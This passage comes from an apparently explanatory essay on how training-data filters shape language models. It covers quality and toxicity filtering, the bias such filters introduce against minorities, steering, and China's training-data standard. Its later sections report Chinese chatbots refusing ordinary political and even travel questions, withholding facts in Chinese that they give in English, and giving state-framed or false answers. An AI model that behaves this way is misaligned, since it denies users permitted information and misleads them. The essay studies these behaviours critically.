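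This is a good argument for filtering, but a weaker one for filtering as strictly as OpenAI did. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested GPT-3's rule at six values of alpha. Each model was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter filtering did not mean less training data. As Gururangan and colleagues report, aggressive filtering made the models worse at the tasks they were later tested on. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers the possible explanation that such filters help because they discard bad text, not because the remaining text resembles the reference set. If so, developers could get much of the benefit by removing gibberish and spam while keeping competent pages about home inspection. The paper also describes a classifier that had learned to treat short texts as good because its reference texts were short.

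Benchmarks of language understanding seldom include African American English, as Deas, Vente and colleagues point out in *Data Caricatures* (2025). A developer who selects training data by scores on these benchmarks would hardly notice if a model became worse at understanding the dialect.

Quality filtering and moral filtering also overlap in practice. *Apertus* describes the educational collections that its team exempted from toxicity filtering as "considered filtered already", so a quality filter took the place of a toxicity filter. This may be reasonable, since a page that passes as teaching material is probably less likely to be abusive. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested only classifiers of the GPT-3 type, so their results do not settle whether it is.

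### What developers use now

Few recent open collections define quality by resemblance to Wikipedia and books. The DataComp-LM team tried a reference mix like GPT-3's but chose a different one. Its examples of good text are computer-generated instructions with answers and top-voted replies from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The team keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages. Reddit users' votes still help define quality, but the votes now go to clear explanations rather than interesting links.

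FineWeb-Edu used a language model's ratings instead of reference texts to filter pages. Meta's Llama 3 rated some pages for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those ratings predicted them for the rest of the web.

The Olmo 3 team sorts pages into 24 topics, then ranks them by quality within each topic, as Ettinger and colleagues describe. A page about houses is therefore ranked against other pages on its topic rather than against political news. This should reduce the subject preferences that Lucy and colleagues found. However, the team still decides how much of each topic to use, and the ranking may favor some writing styles within a topic.

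Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a more elaborate version for a model with downloadable weights. The company wrote instructions for a large language model to judge pages, had it label several hundred thousand of them, and trained a small classifier on the labels. It also collected difficult test pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects that a filter would reject if it confused quality with respectability. Reflection AI measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one, where guessing gives 50%. DataComp-LM's classifier scored 65%, FineWeb-Edu's 52% and the company's own 91%. The company's classifier had an advantage because the company had chosen the pages and the labels. But in training tests, the DataComp-LM classifier also needed about 35% more computing power to match the results of the company's classifier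 on general web text.

Reflection AI also found that strict selection worked best for small models. As the test models grew, the best share of the ranked web text to keep rose from 15% to 30%, and the company kept 45% for the final model. These percentages apply to the text left after earlier steps had removed most of the raw web text.

### Newer measurements of the skew

Deas and colleagues tested how 16 newer filters, including those of DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu, treat dialect. They ran the filters on equal numbers of web texts that a detector had classed as African American English or as the English typical of white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English texts. Such texts made up about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb, a general collection, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is drawn from it.

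The detector is a serious weakness. Dodge and colleagues used the same one on C4, and Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check its results there. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the C4 texts that the detector labeled with the highest confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter comparison used texts labeled with similarly high confidence, so some of the "African American" texts that the filters rejected may have been spam. Two of the three exceptions were filters trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about musicians. That might explain why they gave such lists high scores.

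The supply of text may also matter more than the filters. Most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation in African American English above song lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are rare online. The study did not examine wealth, education or rural location, so it does not show whether newer classifiers share the preferences that Gururangan and colleagues found in GPT-3's filter.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counted politically slanted documents from news outlets it had labelled as left- or right-leaning. In Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 team's collection, 84.6% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. But the paper's list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones. The figure was also almost the same, at 85.9%, for RefinedWeb, whose makers used no quality classifier. The quality filter is therefore unlikely to be the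 main cause of the imbalance.

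## Removing offensive material: DALL·E 2 and the toxic-text experiments

Most of the studies of word lists and quality filters counted what the filters removed. To find out what a filter does to a model, researchers have to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data and compare the two. OpenAI did this in 2022 for DALL·E 2, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions. Several groups have run similar experiments on text.

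### How a filter for sexual images made women rarer

DALL·E 2 was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company trained one classifier to filter out graphic violence and another to filter out sexual content. It began with a few hundred examples per category, then had people label more pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It set the thresholds to catch nearly everything, even though this caused many false alarms, because adding something to a model later is easier than removing it. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy.

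OpenAI tested the filters on GLIDE, an earlier image generator, by training one copy on the whole collection and another on the filtered version. The filtered copy produced less explicit pictures, as intended, but it also portrayed women less often. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

The filters used only the images, so OpenAI could measure the side effect from the captions. After filtering, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions and "man" 6% less often.

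OpenAI suspected two causes. Pictures on the internet may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, for instance because of how OpenAI had defined sexual content. The company did not measure how much each cause contributed. The filter changed the ratio of men to women in the training data, and an image generator tends to reproduce such ratios when the prompt doesn't specify the person's sex, so a filter aimed at sexual pictures also affected a prompt with no sexual content.

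### Restoring the balance by reweighting

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the remaining pictures count more during training. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats but 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats. If each dog picture counts twice, the model learns as if the two were equally common again.

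In the real collection, OpenAI did not want to list every affected category by hand. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, showing it equal numbers from both. Pictures of a kind that the filters often removed are relatively more common in the unfiltered collection, so the classifier gives them a higher probability of coming from there. The weight of a picture is

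weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the pet example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered pictures and 1/3 of the filtered ones, which gives a dog a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 1.5. A cat gets a weight of 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat, which restores the equal split between them.

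This only works if the classifier is fairly crude. A powerful one could learn exactly which pictures the filters remove, and would then give every remaining picture the same weight. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but could not tell whether the filters would have removed a particular picture.

After reweighting, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered captions, and "man" was 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post lists the two words in the opposite order here, but the earlier figures it repeats show which change belongs to which word.) Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequency.

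Reweighting only undoes the filter's own effect. The unfiltered copy already drew more men than women as chief executives, and OpenAI did not try to change that. Reweighting also does not bring back deleted pictures. It gives more influence to the remaining pictures of women, so whatever variety the filter removed is still missing.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that for the next version, the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones, for example for hateful imagery. It relaxed the broad filters partly to get more training data and partly because they had removed so many pictures of women. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked White, female and young, so OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to ask for a wider range of people. An early version also sometimes made suggestive pictures from harmless prompts,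 especially of women. OpenAI dealt with this through output screening, in which a classifier checked each finished picture and the system generated a new one if the picture was flagged.

### How toxicity classifiers score text

In research on text, the usual tool has been Perspective API, a service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw trained it on comments from online forums that people had labelled as toxic or not. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and developers choose a threshold above which they remove or block the text. The score estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a text scoring 0.7 is therefore not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.5.

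The people who label such comments usually know nothing about who wrote them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed how this disadvantages African American English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though the second sentence means the same in the dialect and is not rude there.

The researchers then trained their own classifiers on two popular collections of labelled tweets. One classifier wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English. The other wrongly marked 26% of harmless tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned English. It also classified as harmless 31% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled as abusive, hateful or spam,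 compared with 4% of such tweets in African American English.

These figures rely on the same dialect detector that Dodge and colleagues used on C4, and that detector makes many mistakes. Sap and colleagues therefore repeated the test on tweets by about 4,100 people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the first collection was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American, a smaller gap than the one found with the detector. The paper acknowledges that this comparison assumes neither group's tweets are more offensive on average.

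Part of the problem lies with the people who label the text. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked online workers whether each tweet could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33% when the researchers told workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, and to 30% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

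Words for minorities cause false alarms for a different reason. Many abusive comments attack gay people or Muslims, so the words "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on those examples can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse.

### Damage to text by and about minorities

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested the effects of cleaning training data with such a classifier. They made three filtered versions of C4 by removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on these versions.

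The filters reduced toxic output. The researchers gave each model the beginnings of sentences and let it continue each one 25 times. The unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the harmless beginnings, while the three filtered models did so for 28%, 20% and 17%. Human raters also judged the filtered models to be less toxic.

Output screening worked better than any data filter. The researchers let the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. This cut the rate from 44% to 5%. Combining screening with the strictest data filter cut it to 1%.

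As the models became less toxic, Perspective's scores became less reliable. Human raters judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic after filtering than before, and with the strongest measures most were false alarms. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Further filtering to lower the score might therefore mainly remove mentions of gay people.

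The strictest filter also made the model worse in general. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, rose to about the level of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Predictions worsened more for some groups. The unfiltered model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, but the filtered models were worse at predicting the sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English, which the unfiltered model had already predicted poorly, than for White-aligned tweets.

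Output screening seemed to do much less damage, with small and similar losses for every group. But Welbl and colleagues show that this measure can hide severe bias. If a screen lets through any given text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose a screen blocks 99% of all passages about actresses, and each passage is 100 tokens long. The loss then rises by at most ln(100) / 100, or about 0.05, which hardly anyone would notice. A large gap between groups is therefore evidence of bias, but a small gap does not show that a system is fair.

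Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage from methods that developers apply after pretraining. They tested four such methods on OpenAI's GPT-2. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered it away from toxic words as it generated text, and one selected the least toxic of ten outputs.

Their test controlled for subject matter better than most, because it used pairs of harmless tweets with the same message in African American English and White-aligned English. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as the number of equally likely words it is in effect choosing between. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for the African American English tweets before steering, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of one steering method. That setting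 is extreme, but milder ones also had unequal effects. With the other steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

Xu and colleagues had online workers compare the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the workers judged the continuations worse when the prompt was in African American English, mostly because the models changed the subject. Xu and colleagues also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

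All four methods relied on the same kind of labelled comments, so the paper attributes the damage to the labels. This suggests that better labels would help, but neither 2021 paper tested that.

### Less toxic output, but worse recognition of toxicity

A model trained on little abusive text may also be bad at detecting abuse, which matters if a website wants to use it for moderation. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. To test detection, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful text and then checked how accurately it classified new examples.

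The table shows results for a version of C4 without the original word-list filter. Changes are percentages relative to a model trained on all the text.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.9 removed | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 |
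| Shutterstock word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 |
| Least toxic 8% removed | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 |

Stricter filtering reduced the models' toxic output more than their ability to recognize toxic text. The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced recognition by about 5%. Most of that loss came from test examples that people had written to fool classifiers, which are probably closest to what a moderator has to deal with. The models also did worse on general questions, by up to 2.7% on average, though this may be because they had less text to learn from.

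These results also show that the word list used to filter C4 reduced offensive output, but it removed 50% more text than the Perspective filter with a threshold of 0.7 for about the same effect. The comparison somewhat favors the Perspective filter because Perspective was also used to score the output.

Removing whole sources from the Pile had smaller effects. Toxic output fell by 6% without books, because novels contain a lot of swearing and sex, and rose by 4% without Wikipedia.

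Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that Google had used for its own models, which favors text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Filtering improved answers to most kinds of questions but raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. The filter's preference for books may be one reason, but it can't be the only one, because removing the text the filter rated highest also raised toxic output, by 10%.

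The size of this increase is uncertain because the researchers trained each version only once and the paper reports two sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4. On one of the three tests of toxic output, that model scored 3.9 in one set and 3.4 in the other. Against the higher scores, the quality filter raised toxic output by only about 3% to 6%. It is safer to conclude that the quality filter did not reduce toxic output, so a developer can't use a quality filter in place of a toxicity filter of this kind.

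Longpre and colleagues advised developers to give priority to recognition during pretraining, since they can curb toxic output later.

### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this advice further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suggested that a model trained on more toxic text might end up less toxic after post-training, because developers could more easily suppress a concept that the model represents clearly.

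The argument starts from how language models seem to store concepts. At each step, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. One can picture such a list as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept, or feature, as a direction in that space. There are more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

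entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity is entangled with informal speech, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity also disturbs its informal speech.

The researchers first tested the idea on a toy model that had to learn 12 features, in the form of artificial sequences, with only four dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 in this case. Typical features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Sequences that the researchers made rare had a higher entanglement, which fell towards that of the others as the researchers added examples. By analogy, a model trained on cleaned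 text, where toxicity is rare, should have a more entangled representation of toxicity.

They then trained real language models with about 1 billion parameters, using the design of the Allen Institute's Olmo. Every model received the same amount of text from C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture.

To measure how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a probe on each attention head, a small component that relates words to each other. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than with none, but the number of heads with very accurate probes also grew, and the next step depends on those heads.

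That step was steering, which shifts a model's activations while it writes, in this case away from the direction associated with toxic text. Li and colleagues steered the 30 most accurate heads at three strengths. They took prompts from the test sets ToxiGen, which concerns minorities, and RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of sentence beginnings from the web. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100. The table compares the models with 0% and 10% 4chan text.

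| Steering | 4chan text | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, adding 4chan posts to the training data made the model more toxic. With steering, models trained on 4chan posts were less toxic than the model trained without them, at every steering strength. Toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that proportion, the steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan posts.

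The table somewhat overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same steering strength reduced its general ability more. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, since both lost about the same amount of general ability. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is clearest with weak steering, where it did better on both tests and lost almost no general ability.

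The effect also appeared when Li and colleagues post-trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model then scored 29.7 for toxicity, and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0. After training on good examples alone, the two models differed by only about two points. Li and colleagues also tested the models with 200 prompts designed to break their restraint. Under strong steering, these prompts succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be chance.

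The models scored between 31% and 33% on a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, whatever the mixture. Guessing gives 25%, so models this small could hardly have shown any loss of knowledge.

### How far the 4chan result goes

The models were tiny by the standards of 2026 and trained on little text, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment. 4chan is also an extreme source. The comparison model learned from C4, which had already been filtered with the word list. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.6% of C4's documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% in the training data of GPT-2. The experiment did not include a model trained on ordinary web text with no toxicity filter. Such text might already contain enough abuse for a model to represent it clearly, in which case nobody would need to add 4chan posts.

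Perspective was the only measure of toxicity, and the DeepMind study found it least reliable on the output of heavily detoxified models. If its errors were mostly false alarms here too, the steered models may have been even less toxic than their scores suggest. But it may also have missed prejudice expressed in polite language. Human raters could have settled this. It will soon be impossible to repeat the test with Perspective, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the tool will shut down after 31 December 2026.

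The method also has a practical risk, because it produces a base model that is more toxic than usual and relies on later steering to correct it. If a developer publishes the base model, anyone can use it without the steering.

No direct replication on larger models seems to have appeared, but two other studies are relevant. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained very small models on about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and transcripts of people talking to children. A classifier marked 3% of the sentences as toxic. Deleting them made the models less likely to prefer a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, but slightly reduced their language ability. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences had a smaller effect, so the benefit did not come merely from having less text.

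This does not contradict the 4chan result, because Trhlik and colleagues measured stereotypes rather than abusive language and did not steer the models afterwards. Their result suggests that deletion helps when nobody will correct the model later. Their models were also even smaller than Li and colleagues' models.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to keep harmful material in the training data without teaching a model to imitate it. They used classifiers to score web pages for harm and a language model to rewrite unsafe ones with an explanation. They turned the worst pages into moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also inserted a marker into harmful passages so that the finished model could avoid continuations likely to contain the marker. Attempts to obtain harmful answers from their 1.7-billion-parameter model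 succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% without these measures. The model did equally well on standard tests but refused somewhat more harmless requests.

Rewriting can lose information too. One page in the paper described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that people once did hurtful things because of racism, and the published excerpt mentions neither the town nor the year. Maini and colleagues also tested whether a model helps with harmful requests, which the 4chan study did not test. But both studies found that developers can make a model safer without deleting all the offensive text, provided they also give the model a way to distinguish it from other text.

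Commercial developers still remove some material from their training data. Reflection AI, for example, removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text of its Beam model. During post-training, it also trained a separate copy of the model on safety principles, then taught the final model to combine that copy's behavior with the skills of a more capable one.

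## China's national standard for training data and answers

Reflection AI and OpenAI decided for themselves what to remove from their training data, whereas Chinese companies follow a state standard. GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, limits what chatbots may be trained on and sets tests for their answers. It is probably the fullest acceptability standard that any government has published. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the text of the standard, lists a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among its drafting organisations, along with Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which are themselves subject to the rules.

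### The 31 risks

An appendix lists 31 "safety risks" in training data and answers, in five groups:

- Violations of "socialist core values" (8 risks), including subversion, separatism, harming the national image, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information.
- Discrimination (9), for instance by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health.
- Commercial violations (5), such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets.
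- Violations of other people's rights (7), such as defamation and breaches of privacy.
- Failings in sensitive services such as medical advice (2), where an answer grossly contradicts science or "mainstream perception", or is useless.

The list treats political dissent and prejudice as the same kind of problem, and companies use the same tools against both. It also leaves much open to interpretation. Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls, such as "other types of discriminatory content", and the rest have no definitions or examples. "Harming the national image" could cover a joke about Xi Jinping or a report on air pollution. The standard expects each company to set its own criteria for recognising each risk.

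### The 5% rule on a sample of 1,000 pages

The first test is a form of source ranking based on what a source contains. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a data supplier or a ready-made training collection, a company must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means any of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, the company takes another sample and excludes the source if it fails.

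Suppose a company samples 1,000 pages from a newspaper's website. The site passes if 50 pages (5%) contain forbidden content, but if 51 do, the company has to exclude the whole site. Forbidden content in the newspaper's political articles could therefore also exclude its sports reports and recipes. C4's word list could exclude a page because of one word, but it did not exclude the rest of the website.

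For a site near the limit, the result depends partly on which pages are sampled. The standard sets no sample size or margin of error for this test. In a random sample of 1,000 pages, a site where 4% of pages are forbidden will fail about one time in 20, and a site with 6% will pass about one time in ten.

The result also depends on what the company counts as one source. Suppose the 1,000 pages come from a ready-made collection of ten websites, with 100 pages from each. One site has 45 forbidden pages and the others have none. The collection passes because only 4.5% of the sample is forbidden, but that site would fail on its own, with 45%.

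The company must then filter all the data from the sources that passed, using word lists, classifiers, manual checks or other methods. An appendix describes how to check the result. People examine at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and software examines at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean. The software check will find almost nothing if the company uses the same classifier that filtered the data, because that classifier will miss the same items again.

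Companies that use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio. Material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign.

### The word library and the question banks

The appendix on testing describes a word library with at least 10,000 entries, which companies should update at least once a week. It should have at least 200 entries for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500 entries, so a company can choose the other 7,500. Weekly updates allow a company to add the name of a person or place within days of a scandal.

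Unlike Shutterstock's list, the Chinese lists are not public. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, writes in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* that they most likely include Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet, Taiwan and the names of top leaders.

The standard requires a company to test the finished model with at least 1,000 questions, drawn from a set of at least 2,000 that covers all 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks. The test applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't get a failing model to pass by adding a guardrail.

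An average like this can hide a complete failure on one subject. The question bank needs only 50 questions on gender discrimination, 2.5% of 2,000. A model could give sexist answers to all of them and still pass comfortably if it did well on the rest.

The standard also limits excessive refusal. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to obtain illegal content, and it must answer all others. To test this, a company builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

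The second bank must include questions about China's system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore can't comply by making its model refuse everything that mentions China, and has to teach it acceptable answers instead. The refusal test measures only whether the model answers, so a false but patriotic account of a historical event would pass.

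The limit on refusals may also be easy to meet. CEIAS points out that the harmless questions are not public and that the companies most likely write them. A model can pass while still refusing many innocent questions close to a sensitive subject. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) report that DeepSeek, before the standard took effect, refused their request for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

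### What is binding

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the document is not a law. Its main text sets requirements, while both appendices are "for reference". But the main text uses the first appendix's list of risks to define its rules, so that list has more weight than its label suggests. The second appendix contains most of the numbers.

| Rule | Threshold | Place in the standard |
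|---|---|---|
| Exclude a source with too much forbidden content | more than 5% | requirement |
| Filter all training data | none given | requirement |
| Answers free of the 31 risks | at least 90% | requirement |
| Refuse extreme questions and answer all others | none given | requirement |
| Clean training data after filtering | 96% by hand, 98% by software | reference method |
| Word library | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | reference method |
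| Refusals in the bank of questions to refuse | at least 95% | reference method |
| Refusals in the bank of questions to answer | at most 5% | reference method |

The standard gets its legal force from the Interim Measures for generative AI, which China issued in 2023. As Pan and Xu explain, the measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before its public launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS.

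According to its introduction, the standard is meant to support this registration, so a company that ignores the reference methods would presumably have to convince the regulator some other way. The regulator may also ask for more than the standard specifies. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model should refuse. About half of the questions to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

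It also checks companies after launch. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. However, the American research center that translated the standard is unsure whether China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

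### How often Chinese models refuse or give wrong answers

No study has compared models before and after the standard took effect. The best evidence is about the wider system of control that the standard belongs to. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

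When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even without counting refusals.

The difference in accuracy was less consistent. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were in the same range as the American models.

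In one wrong answer, a model disputed the question, replying that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another model described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law", without mentioning censorship. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. This last error may be ordinary fabrication by a weak model, since seven of the nine models dated from 2023.

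### Why the language gap points to intervention

A Chinese model might avoid these subjects even if no one designed it to. China has censored its internet for decades, so the Chinese web pages used to train a model contain little about protests. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English.

All the models refused more often when asked in Chinese than in English, perhaps partly because Chinese state media also appear in American models' training data. But this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that the developers intervened. If the training text were the main cause of the refusals, a Chinese model should answer much more freely in English, where uncensored accounts are plentiful, and an American model should become evasive in Chinese.

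Two other results support this. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, so the Chinese models were not simply more cautious or less capable. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu acknowledge that its academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate, and they stress that their study does not prove the regulations caused the refusals.

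The language comparison also can't show at which stage a developer intervened. Deliberately deleting pages about Tiananmen in both languages before training might also produce a small language gap. The high refusal rates point more towards post-training or screening, because a model that lacks information would be more likely to guess than to refuse.

The gap between languages can be small even when a model is not open in either. *Model Audit*, an online comparison of models' answers, finds a small gap for the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro because its English answers already strongly favor the Chinese government. For example, the model describes China's legal system in English as "fundamentally fair and just".

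Some models answer very differently in Chinese and English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Gaps in its training data can't explain those refusals, since the model evidently had the facts. Other models in the same test answered in Chinese but used official framing, which appeared in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of those from DeepSeek. A test that counts only refusals would miss these cases.

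In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, changing only whether they were set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. This is stronger evidence than an average difference between two groups of models, which Liu and colleagues found depends on which models are included.

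They also varied whether a request criticised the government and whether it would help people organise. Help with organising increased refusals more than criticism did, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in China's censorship of social media, which left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, because they also refused some criticism unrelated to organising. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a company risks punishment if it leaves forbidden content available but loses little by blocking too much.

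### DeepSeek's reasoning and its final answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles that China had censored. They asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue.

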